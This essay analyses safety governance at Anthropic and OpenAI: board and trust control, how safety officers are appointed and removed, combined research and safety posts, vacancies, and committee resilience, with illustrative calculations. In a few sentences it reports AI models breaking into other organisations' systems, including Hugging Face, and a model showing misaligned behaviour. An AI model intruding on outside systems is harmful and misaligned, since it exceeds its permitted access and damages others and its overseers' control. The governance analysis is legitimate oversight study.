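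The trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz thinks the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have gone, and the published terms largely support this. The trust would still choose a majority of the directors, and the founders' block of votes would no longer exist. A large, scattered group of Class A shareholders would presumably hold the general vote.

Anthropic also plans to divide its directors at that point into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year, according to a Reuters article carried by KSL. Delaware law by default lets shareholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause. Shareholders would therefore find it harder to remove a director who supported an unpopular delay, but also one who ignored a safety problem.

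Anthropic has specified how many founders must leave, and for how many days, before the founders' special share lapses. But the governance section of its Responsible Scaling Policy has no comparable rule for replacing the Responsible Scaling Officer.

### The chain at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises company leaders who also decide whether to renew its members' one-year terms. A member who often advised against launches could therefore lose their place when their term ends, without anyone having to dismiss them or explain why.

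Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depend on the person they advise for renewal, while Anthropic's trustees, who also serve one-year terms, depend on their fellow trustees. The threat of removal may matter less for an advisory group, because an executive who can overrule advice has little need to replace the adviser. It could still make members less candid, and candid advice is the main thing the group provides.

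The head of preparedness has been an ordinary management post, and OpenAI could empty it simply by giving Aleksander Mądry other work. A reassignment like that can end an officer's authority while leaving their employment intact, and an officer who suspected retaliation would probably find it harder to prove than after a dismissal. (There is no evidence that Mądry's move was a punishment.)

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove all of the company's directors. OpenAI confirmed this power in its October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, so it cannot drop the arrangement just by revising a voluntary framework. It could ask to renegotiate, and one commentator told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI sought changes to the agreement if its structure interfered with a stock market listing.

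The foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has more direct power than Anthropic's trust, which ordinarily has to work through the directors it elects. The SSC can halt a release without first changing who runs the company, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The committee's independence depends partly on who sits on the foundation's and the company's boards. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board as an observer without a vote.

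### The chief executive's seat on the 2024 committee

The SSC was much less independent when OpenAI's board created it in May 2024, shortly after the two leaders of the company's long-term safety research resigned. The board appointed Altman to the committee with three other directors: Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Bret Taylor, who chaired it. Several senior employees were also members, including Mądry, then head of preparedness. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board, on which Altman also sat.

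Critics objected that Altman would be helping to judge safety practices for which he was responsible. Any employee on the committee who thought the chief executive had been careless would also have had to argue that in front of him. There were reasons to include him, since he knew the company's plans and management might have ignored recommendations from a committee that worked without him. But the committee could have questioned him closely without giving him a seat.

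In September 2024, after the 90-day review, OpenAI made the SSC an independent board committee with Kolter as chair and without Altman. This removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but Altman remained a member of the board, which had created the committee and ranked above it.

The table shows how people are appointed to and removed from the main roles at both companies. SB 53 is listed only for employees because its protection against retaliation does not cover directors or trustees as such.

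| Role | Who appoints | Who can remove | Stated term or grounds | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSO | Not stated in the RSP's governance section | Not stated there | Not stated there | Anthropic's promise to protect staff who report breaches; SB 53 |
| Anthropic's trust-elected directors | LTBT, with a further approval for one seat | LTBT | No grounds reported | Founders and public investors do not elect these seats |
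| LTBT trustees | Fellow trustees, by majority vote | Fellow trustees, by declining to renew a term | Renewable one-year terms | Management does not vote on appointments |
| OpenAI's SAG members | Leadership decides on renewals | Leadership, by declining to renew a term | Renewable one-year terms | SB 53 |
| OpenAI's head of preparedness | Management | Management | Employment at will, unless a contract differs | SB 53 |
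| OpenAI's SSC members | The foundation's board | The foundation's board | No grounds reported | The chair has no seat on the company's board |
| OpenAI's company directors | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation | No grounds reported | None reported |

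## Safety posts combined with executive or research posts

A chief executive will find it hard to dismiss a safety officer whom the company also needs for other work. At Anthropic and OpenAI, people who help build the models are now also responsible for identifying dangerous ones. The two people Anthropic has named as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) were both co-founders with senior technical posts. OpenAI combined the roles on a larger scale in July 2026, when it placed its safety teams under a vice president who also has research duties.

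### Anthropic's handover in 2024

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has promised to have a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Jared Kaplan took over the role from Sam McCandlish in October 2024 and remained chief science officer, a post he already held when he submitted his *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* to the US Senate in December 2023. McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer, according to the website AI Productivity.

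This handover was close to ideal in one respect, because the outgoing officer was still available to explain his decisions. He also gave up only one of his two posts, so Anthropic didn't have to replace a technical leader at the same time.

Anthropic released version 2.0 of the policy that month and admitted four lapses in the policy's first year. The company had replaced some autonomy tasks without updating the policy and had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin the policy required.

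Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, so that staff would not rush them. The change may well have been sensible, but outsiders would trust such a judgement more from someone with no stake in the research schedule.

Anthropic also advertised for a *Head of Responsible Scaling*, who would lead a team working on capability tests, safety measures, policy drafting and risk governance. In a related advertisement from September 2024, it described the risk governance work as "independent oversight and assurance" that it was keeping its commitments. A full-time head could have offset some of the weaknesses of a part-time RSO, since Kaplan could have kept the authority while somebody without a research programme did the daily checking. But the new head would only have made recommendations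 to leadership.

Anthropic does not appear to have announced an appointment, and the governance section of the current RSP does not mention the post. The company may have hired someone quietly, given the work to another team or dropped the plan.

Kaplan is probably still the RSO. NeuronFeed's *Jared Kaplan*, an online profile from around June 2026, lists him as RSO and McCandlish as chief architect. A third-party profile is weak evidence, but no successor seems to have been announced. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was still in force when the company updated its policy page on December 2, 2026, but that version does not name the RSO.

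### OpenAI's merger of safety and research

In July 2026, Wired reporter Zeff revealed that Johannes Heidecke was leaving OpenAI. Heidecke had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and became head of safety systems in 2024, after Lilian Weng left to co-found another AI company. His work covered model alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

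His departure followed a reorganisation that was meant to bring safety and research together. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. She had been vice president of research and head of alignment, and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while OpenAI looked for a permanent head.

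Glaese reports to Chen, as the newsletter aidatumpoint notes in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*. Under the ordinary reporting line, a concern that reaches Jain must therefore pass through two research executives before reaching the chief executive. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may offer another route, since the merger did not change its formal right to make recommendations about launches.

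According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had moved its safety organisation under a research lead. The company does not seem to have settled where its safety organisation should report.

In the week Glaese took on the larger job, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, then its most capable model for agentic coding, and said that it showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Joshua Achiam, who had spent nine years on safety research at OpenAI, announced his departure the same week. Sandhini Agarwal, another former leader of safety teams, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios also cites a Wired report that the reorganisation of the alignment teams was "messy", and that it coincided with the discovery that OpenAI's models had broken into other organisations' systems.

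### The case for giving one person both jobs

OpenAI explained the merger mostly as a matter of timing. Chen wrote in the memo that the company was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that integration would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

This argument is reasonable, because a team that first sees a model a month before launch can do little except ask for a delay, while a team present during training can ask for different data or closer monitoring when changes are still easy to make. A check before launch would also have missed the research model that broke into Hugging Face that July.

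But OpenAI could assign safety staff to training teams from the start and still have them report to someone outside research. Chen's reason therefore supports early involvement more than it supports the new reporting line. A better argument for the reporting line is that researchers may respond faster to a request from their own vice president than to one from another department.

Anthropic's case is stronger on expertise and standing. Kaplan co-wrote a well-known 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power. He is unusually well placed to judge what the next model might be able to do, or whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. An officer hired from a compliance background would have to rely on someone else's judgment. As a co-founder, Kaplan can also probably refuse to approve a launch without worrying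 much about his career, though there is no public example of him doing so.

A research leader can also assign people and computing power to safety work, while a separate safety officer has to ask for them. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to its new Superalignment team, which worked on controlling much more capable future systems. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, but having a senior research executive in charge did not protect it. Leike wrote on leaving in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team after both men left.

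### Reviewing one's own work

The most obvious objection to a combined post is that the holder reviews work they are partly responsible for. Kaplan approves risk assessments of models that his own area helps to produce. Even if money did not matter to him, he might be slow to believe that a research approach he favoured had produced something dangerous.

The same objection applies to Glaese, who came to the job as head of alignment. If a test shows that a model deceives its users, the result may reflect badly on her own teams' methods. OpenAI had this problem to some extent before the merger, since Heidecke was responsible for alignment work and for tests of dangerous capabilities. The merger moved these combined responsibilities higher in the company and added research to them.

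Anthropic's RSP bars organisations with a financial interest in the company from serving as outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The individual reviewers, and everyone above them in their organisation, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. A co-founder could not meet this standard. It is understandable to treat the RSO differently, since an internal officer is supposed to be an insider, but the governance section has no conflict-of-interest rule for the role. By comparison, European data protection law requires companies to ensure that a data protection officer's other duties create no conflict of interest.

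Competing targets are a separate problem, and this one is clearer at OpenAI. Chen gave the faster pace of training as a reason to integrate safety, but he also leads the research organisation that does the training. For safety staff to delay a model, the executives above them have to miss their own deadlines. According to The Next Web, critics say a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately.

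Executives with such targets do sometimes hold back. OpenAI slowed work on its next model in early August, within weeks of the merger. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic listed on the stock market that same month, when a pause was presumably unwelcome to investors.

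These pauses are good evidence that people with commercial duties can still act cautiously. They are weaker evidence that a combined safety post works, because a chief executive who wants to pause doesn't need an officer to force the decision. A better test would be a case where a research leader with safety duties stopped a launch that the chief executive wanted, but neither company has publicly described one.

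Combined posts also make a departure more disruptive. If Kaplan left Anthropic, the company would need a new chief science officer and a new RSO at once. It would probably search harder for the scientist, since competitors would be gaining ground, and might give the safety post to whichever executive was available. At OpenAI, the merger may have softened the effect of Heidecke's exit, because the safety teams already reported to a senior executive. But if Glaese left too, OpenAI would lose the person in charge of both research and safety. If it still had only an interim head of safety systems, it would also have no permanent safety leader directly below her post.

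### How much a second signature adds

Anthropic requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a Risk Report. Requiring two approvals should catch more mistakes than requiring one, but the benefit is smaller if the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

Let *a* be the chance that the first signatory wrongly approves an unsafe release, and *b* the chance that the second does. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0 if one person's mistake reveals nothing about whether the other will make it too. The chance that both wrongly approve is:

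ab + ρ√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

The first term, ab, is the chance that both signatories are wrong if their errors are independent. The second term adds the errors they share. If each signatory wrongly approves 20% of unsafe releases, ab is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. With a correlation of 0.5, the total is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. These figures are illustrative.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Both wrongly approve | If the first wrongly approves, chance that the second does too |
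|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

If the two signatories always agree, the company has the same 20% error rate as it would with one.

The formula also helps compare an expert insider with a less expert outsider. If the chief executive still wrongly approves 20% of unsafe releases, an RSO who runs research wrongly approves only 10%, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both will approve 8% of unsafe releases. An RSO whose errors were independent of the chief executive's could wrongly approve 40% of them with the same result. Expertise is valuable, but an expert who tends to make the same mistakes as the chief executive may add no more protection than a much weaker judge who doesn't.

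Two independent signatories will also block more safe releases than two who think alike. If each wrongly refuses 10% of safe releases, together they will block 19% when their errors are independent, but only 10% when they always agree. A company that cares a lot about speed therefore has a reason to prefer signatories who think alike.

ρ is higher when the signatories own shares in the same company, answer for the same launch date or have worked together so long that they make the same assumptions. It is also higher when one defers to the other, or when they discuss the case and reach a joint view before either has formed their own. At least some of these conditions are likely to apply to a chief executive and an RSO who are both co-founders.

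Both executives at Anthropic also rely on the same evidence, a Risk Report by the same experts with the same feedback attached. If the tests behind it don't have the model reason step by step, as some tests did not before the 2024 handover, the model may look weaker than it is to every reader. Appointing an RSO with no research duties would reduce the conflict of interest but would not correct a misleading score. To correct one, one of the signatories would need to see separate tests or an outside review before signing.

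OpenAI does not require a second signature, but its leaders are supposed to get a second opinion from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). If the SAG's evidence comes mainly from teams that report to the chief research officer, who also advises the chief executive on the launch, the chief executive may hear the same view twice and mistake it for agreement between two independent sources.

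## Vacant posts, acting holders and fallback authority

Anthropic requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to approve a Risk Report, which works only while both posts are filled. If the RSO resigned suddenly, there would be no second approver. The company would need a fallback authority, meaning a person or rule that settles the decision when a role is vacant or its holder is absent or has a conflict of interest.

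### Four rules for an empty post

When a safety oversight post is vacant or its holder is absent, a developer can let decisions go ahead without the post-holder, delay them, send them to a more senior body or hand them to a deputy.

| Rule | What happens to a launch | Pressure to fill the post | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | It goes ahead without the missing person's view | Almost none | Nobody may notice the gap |
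| Block | It waits for a new holder | Strong, because delay costs money | The company may appoint whoever will sign soonest |
| Pass upward | The board or another senior body decides | Moderate, because executives rarely want to take routine launches to the board | Directors have little time and may lack technical knowledge |
| Pass to a deputy | A deputy named in advance decides | Weak, because work carries on | The deputy may have the power without the standing |

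A rule that blocks releases while the approver's post is vacant is much stronger if the board has to confirm the next appointment. Without that check, a chief executive with a finished model could appoint a compliant approver the same day.

A rule that blocks decisions while a safety post is vacant should cover only decisions that add risk. If a model in training starts attacking other companies' computers, staff should be able to switch it off without waiting for a new safety officer.

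### What the current frameworks provide

Anthropic's rules come closest to blocking decisions when a post is vacant. The governance section of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to approve every Risk Report and has no rule for replacing the officer, so on a strict reading approvals stop during a vacancy. Management could presumably name a new or acting RSO the same day. The RSO also interprets the policy, so the person who would normally decide whether approvals must stop is the one who has left. The complaints procedure depends less on one person, since staff can choose between several recipients.

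OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets leadership make decisions without the advice of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The chief executive can also designate someone else to make the final decision. If the SAG could not meet, leadership would probably settle the few questions that the group normally decides.

OpenAI's 2023 framework also had a fast track for responding to severe risks that develop suddenly. Staff could ask the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to handle a report urgently, while its chair worked with leadership on an immediate response. This made the chair essential in an emergency, when a vacancy would be hardest to fill.

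A newer OpenAI proposal, from September 2026, would require developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. If the people who write the documentation had left, training would stop until someone else wrote it. But someone would still have to judge whether the documentation was good enough.

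Among the other developers' 2025 frameworks, Microsoft's lets decision-makers delegate to deputies. At Meta, Amazon and xAI, a vacant safety post would not delay a launch. None of the four companies appears to send a decision to its board because a safety post is vacant.

### OpenAI's head of preparedness

In December 2023, OpenAI's first framework set up a dedicated preparedness team under Aleksander Mądry. In July 2024, the company moved him to AI reasoning work without announcing the change publicly. The news outlet The Information reported the move, which came days before US senators wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking about safety.

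Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, and Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, began managing the team's daily work, according to Obsolete. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) adds that Lilian Weng, then a senior safety executive, shared responsibility for preparedness before she left OpenAI.

Candela left the post around late March 2025 to become what he called an "intern" on a team working on AI in healthcare. He later moved to lead recruiting. OpenAI did not name a new head.

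On December 27, 2025, Altman advertised OpenAI's head of preparedness job on X and warned that it would be "stressful" (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). The new head would develop threat models (accounts of how a model could cause harm), run capability tests, set risk thresholds and decide when a model needed more safeguards.

In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, to lead its own AI safety work. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. He held the post for about five months. When OpenAI reportedly split up the team at the end of July, he moved to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, according to TNW.

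OpenAI, which denies disbanding the team, did not mention a head of preparedness in its reply to TNW. Yet its Frontier Governance Framework, published that May, lists the head of preparedness among the people who can propose changes to the framework.

| Period | Head of preparedness | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to late March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | 8 months |
| Late March 2025 to February 2026 | Nobody named | 10 months |
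| February to end of July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | 5 to 6 months |

### What OpenAI released in the meantime

OpenAI made at least eight major releases during the ten months without a named head:

- GPT-4.1, on April 14, 2025
- o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, on April 16
- ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, on July 17
- gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, on August 5
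- GPT-5, on August 7
- Sora 2, a video generator, on September 30
- GPT-5.1, on November 12
- GPT-5.2, on December 11

Some of these involved difficult judgements. ChatGPT agent was the first product that OpenAI treated as reaching its High level for biological risk. The company could not undo a mistake with gpt-oss by withdrawing the models, because other people would already have copies.

OpenAI says the SAG had already taken over governance. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that the group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, was "functionally heading up all of the governance work". Agarwal had led the SAG for two months by then, so the new arrangement started several weeks before Candela left. OpenAI therefore probably planned the change rather than improvising after a resignation.

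Some evidence suggests that the SAG was doing this work. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's staff trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it. The company reported that the SAG reviewed the results and concluded that the model still fell short of the High level.

But the answer covers only part of the head of preparedness's job. The SAG judges evidence, and the head is responsible for producing much of it, according to OpenAI's later advertisement for the post. The spokesperson said that several teams had taken over this work. Even if each team did its share well, they could all miss a risk that none of them was assigned to cover, and no one person was responsible for noticing it.

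The advertisement is a reason to doubt that the SAG had fully replaced the post. Altman wrote that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately", which sounds as if important work was waiting. But the SAG may have been coping, and OpenAI may have wanted more capacity for more capable models. Rogelberg notes that the company had warned that month that some upcoming models could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk.

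The vacancy may not explain OpenAI's failure to publish a safety report with GPT-4.1. The company said that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. A similar lapse occurred in February 2025, when Candela was still in the post: OpenAI released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing the tool's safety report.

OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, its first such rating, about a month after the reported split of the team. This is evidence that the company could make a costly safety decision under the new arrangement. Astra was a conspicuous case, though, because OpenAI had already warned publicly that the model might reach that level. The lack of a head of preparedness would probably do more harm where nobody had yet warned of the risk.

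### How many decisions fall into a gap

If each holder stays for *h* months and the post is then empty for *g* months, the share of time it is vacant is:

g / (h + g)

If a post is repeatedly filled for 12 months and then empty for 8, it is vacant 40% of the time. If the company makes two major safety decisions a month, it makes 16 during each vacancy.

These figures are illustrative, but OpenAI's record is close to them. In the 24 months from Candela's start to the reported split of the team, the team had no named head for about ten months, or 42% of the time. The eight releases listed above average slightly less than one a month. Counting smaller models, new features and decisions about internal use could easily raise that to two a month.

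Most of the 16 decisions would be routine. Suppose each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being difficult enough that a good head of preparedness might change the outcome. The chance that a gap contains at least one such decision is then 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%.

| Months held | Months empty | Share of time vacant | Decisions in each gap | Chance of at least one difficult decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
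| 12 | 8 | 40% | 16 | 81% |
| 24 | 8 | 25% | 16 | 81% |
| 12 | 4 | 25% | 8 | 57% |

Doubling each holder's tenure reduces the share of time a post is vacant as much as halving the gap between holders does, but it leaves each gap just as dangerous. Halving the gap is probably also easier, because a company can keep a list of candidates but has limited control over whether an officer wants to stay for two years.

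The calculation overstates the effect of a vacancy if other people cover the work, as OpenAI says they did. But it leaves out the time a new holder needs to learn the job. If that takes two months, a post with the original pattern works properly for only 10 months out of 20.

### An empty seat on Anthropic's board

An empty board seat can change who wins a vote. Jay Kreps, one of the four directors the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) had elected to Anthropic's seven-seat board, resigned in May 2026. The trust had not replaced him by October 7, when loops described the company's structure.

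The remaining three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom one group of investors had elected. On a full board, these three would have needed at least one trust-elected director to win a vote. With Kreps gone, they could tie a vote 3–3, and the rules let the chief executive break ties. The trust had therefore lost its majority in practice, although the company's charter had not changed.

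There is no public evidence that the board ever split this way. The chief executive could not break a tie if he had a conflict of interest, so the rule probably would not have protected him in a vote on his own dismissal. The trust could also have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

The trust itself, however, had filled only three of its five seats by mid-October. One seat had opened in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Stubbs's appointment brought the number of trustees to four. Because trustees choose new colleagues by majority vote, they cannot fill the fifth seat if the four split evenly.

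The listing did not remove this weakness. In its preliminary filing, Anthropic described the trust-elected directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that includes vacant seats. One vacancy among the trust's seats could therefore still produce a 3–3 board. Such a vacancy may matter more than before because the founders' special share now controls the election of the other three directors.

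It is less clear whether the trust has filled Kreps's seat, or whether the new charter kept the chief executive's tie-break. Without a tie-break, a tied vote would normally defeat the motion. That would block a Risk Report that needed the board's approval, such as one that relied heavily on competitors' risks. But if the board tied on a motion to stop a launch that management had already approved, the launch would go ahead.

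### The case for and against acting holders

A company can avoid an empty post by appointing an acting holder, who exercises the role's powers temporarily. The best argument for doing so is that a deputy who has sat in on the reviews already knows which test results looked wrong and which questions the last officer left open. Scandinaro arrived at OpenAI with experience from Anthropic and Altman's public support, but he still had to learn how OpenAI worked. Someone like Patwardhan, who had managed the team's daily operations, could have started with much of that knowledge.

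Acting holders usually have less standing than permanent ones. Colleagues may put off a difficult request because they expect a new boss within weeks, and an executive may treat an objection as provisional. An acting holder may also hesitate to start a long investigation or change a threshold that a successor would have to defend.

An acting officer who wants the job permanently has a reason to please whoever will make the appointment. This is a more serious problem in a safety post, because at an AI developer that person may be the executive whose launch is under review. A permanent officer who objects also risks dismissal, but dismissal is a visible step, whereas the company can drop an acting officer by appointing someone else, without having to explain why.

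This pressure varies from person to person. An acting officer who is close to retirement, or who has a secure job to return to and doesn't want the post, may be freer to object than a permanent one. A company could therefore bar acting holders from seeking the permanent post, although it would sometimes lose the best-qualified person. It could instead let the board choose the permanent officer, which would keep the acting holder eligible but give them less reason to please management.

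An acting appointment can also make a vacancy last longer, because the search for a permanent officer becomes less urgent once someone is doing the job. Laws in some other fields limit how long an acting official can serve, but the AI developers' frameworks do not appear to set a limit. OpenAI made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems in July 2026. By mid-August, its spokesperson was calling her "our head of safety" in the reply to TNW, without saying whether the job was still temporary.

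## How committees absorb the loss of members

The acting holder of a safety post has to learn the job and raise objections alone. A committee spreads that work across several people, so the others can continue it when one leaves. OpenAI moved towards a committee in 2025, when it put its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and left the head of preparedness post without a named holder. Google DeepMind also relies on internal councils.

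### What a committee adds to a single officer

Suppose a release officer is the only person who knows that last spring's biology tests were unreliable. If the officer resigns, the company loses that knowledge. If a seven-member committee had discussed the tests and one member left, the other six could explain the problem to the new member. This works only for knowledge that the members share. If one member handles every biology question, the company depends on that member as much as it would on a single officer.

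Committees often have a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to count. A seven-member committee with a quorum of four can lose three people and still act, but if only two members remain, they can't approve a launch for the whole committee. This safeguard works only if the company needs the committee's decision. At OpenAI, executives can go ahead without it, so a committee that falls below its quorum doesn't delay a launch.

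Staggered terms keep a committee's seats from all becoming vacant at once. If a six-member committee replaces two people a year, the newcomers join four colleagues who have served at least a year. If all six terms end on the same day, management can replace the whole committee without dismissing anyone.

A committee is also more likely to leave a written record, because its members need papers before a meeting and have to agree afterwards on what they decided. OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the SAG, along with the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgement. A new member would find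 the record of those conditions especially useful for recognising when an old decision no longer holds.

### What a committee costs

An officer who signs alone knows who will get the blame. Seven members who sign together can each assume that somebody else has checked the awkward appendix. Say a lone officer would check a doubtful test 80% of the time, and so miss it 20% of the time. If each of seven members checks it only 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. But if each checks slightly more than 20% of the time, the committee already does better than the officer. Diffuse responsibility is therefore a serious problem only when members lean on each other very heavily. (These numbers are illustrative.)

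A chair can reduce the problem by assigning each test to one member, although the committee then depends on that member for that test. It also depends on the chair, who usually decides what the group discusses and how long it spends on each question. Larger committees have a secretariat, the staff who circulate papers and keep minutes. A long-serving secretary may be the only person who remembers why the committee accepted a risk two years ago, and the committee can lose that knowledge when the secretary leaves, even if every member stays.

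The people who prepare the evidence may matter most, because members rarely have time to rerun tests. TNW noted that no single team has had a complete view since OpenAI divided its preparedness work among research leaders for each risk area. The SAG may be one of the few groups that still has one, which makes it more important but also dependent on several sets of specialists. OpenAI lets the group seek independent expert opinions on the evidence, which should help when members already suspect a problem.

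A committee can lose access to some of these specialists even when its membership stays the same. Of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026, Jasmine Wang had co-led its safety cases programme, while Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, according to the letter by Korbak and colleagues. They addressed the letter to the SAG among others, so presumably none of them sat on that committee. Their dismissal would not have affected its quorum, but it removed people who could have explained some of the most difficult evidence.

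### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group since 2025

The SAG was more than a year old when OpenAI consolidated safety governance under it. In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the SAG as a "cross-functional body" that evaluated risk levels, thresholds and mitigations.

Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired it after the consolidation. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Agarwal's job included "all of the evaluation calls" about which mitigations were necessary.

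This arrangement sounds closer to a single officer with advisers than to a committee that decides together. OpenAI's published rules support that reading, since they have the chair make any final decisions the group needs. Leadership appoints the chair and all the members, and OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate.

OpenAI wants the members' renewable one-year terms to provide both continuity and fresh perspectives. The terms are much better at bringing in fresh perspectives, because continuity depends on leadership reappointing people. OpenAI does not specify whether the terms end on different dates, but even if they do, leadership could replace the entire group within twelve months. It also does not specify the number of members, a quorum, a voting rule, a deputy for the chair or a deadline for filling an empty seat.

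These appointment rules complicate the Future of Life Institute's proposal to stop leadership from overruling the SAG. If the group's advice became binding, leadership would have more reason to pick members, and especially a chair, who were likely to agree with leadership.

It is unclear who chairs the SAG now. Agarwal's one-year term would have ended around February 2026 unless leadership renewed it, and she left OpenAI that July. The company does not appear to have named a successor or published a list of members. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation announced Paul Christiano's arrival on the board's Safety and Security Committee.

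### Separate departures and joint ones

A simple calculation shows how much protection a committee gives. Suppose it has seven members and a quorum of four, each member has a 30% chance of leaving during the year, and nobody replaces those who go. The committee loses its quorum if at least four leave. If the departures are independent, the chance of exactly *k* departures is:

C(7, *k*) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁷⁻ᵏ

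Here C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from seven. The chance is 9.7% for four departures, 2.5% for five and about 0.4% for six or seven, for a total of 12.6%. If a single officer with the same 30% chance of leaving held the role, the chance of it becoming vacant would be more than twice as high.

The committee may lose a necessary skill before it loses its quorum. If only two members understand biological risk tests, the probability that both leave is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. In about half of those cases, at least four other members remain, so the committee can still meet and approve a biology assessment, even though no remaining member understands the tests.

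If members leave independently, as in the calculation so far, the chance of losing the quorum is 12.6%. A further 10% chance that one reorganisation removes everyone raises it to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.126, or about 21%. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

| What the company loses within a year | Separate departures only | With a 10% chance of a reorganisation that removes everyone |
|---|---|---|
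| A single officer | 30% | 37% |
| The quorum of four on a seven-member committee | 12.6% | 21% |
| Both biology specialists | 9% | 18% |
| The quorum of six on an eleven-member committee | 7.8% | 17% |

Committees protect much better against separate departures than against joint ones. Adding members helps a little, but in this example it cannot bring a committee's risk below 10%, and neither can filling empty seats promptly. If the seven-member committee filled its empty seats at the end of each quarter, its annual chance of losing the quorum through separate departures would fall from 12.6% to about 0.6%. Nearly all the remaining risk would come from the reorganisation.

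A 30% annual chance of leaving is not especially pessimistic for senior safety staff at OpenAI. When the company formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, five of the members were employees: Aleksander Mądry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki. Obsolete found that by April 2025 only Knight, the head of security, and Pachocki, the chief scientist, were still in the same or similar jobs. If each member had a 30% chance of leaving in a year, a group of five would lose three or more only about 16% of the time. However, five people are too few to establish the true rate.

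Departures also tend to come in groups. Schulman and Weng left OpenAI three months apart, and both ended up at Thinking Machines, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati. Agarwal, the SAG's last publicly known chair, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, both left in July 2026, as the company was reorganising the teams that supplied the SAG's evidence. The framework has the SAG oversee its implementation "in partnership with" the leader of the safety organisation, which made Heidecke the executive the group was supposed to work with.

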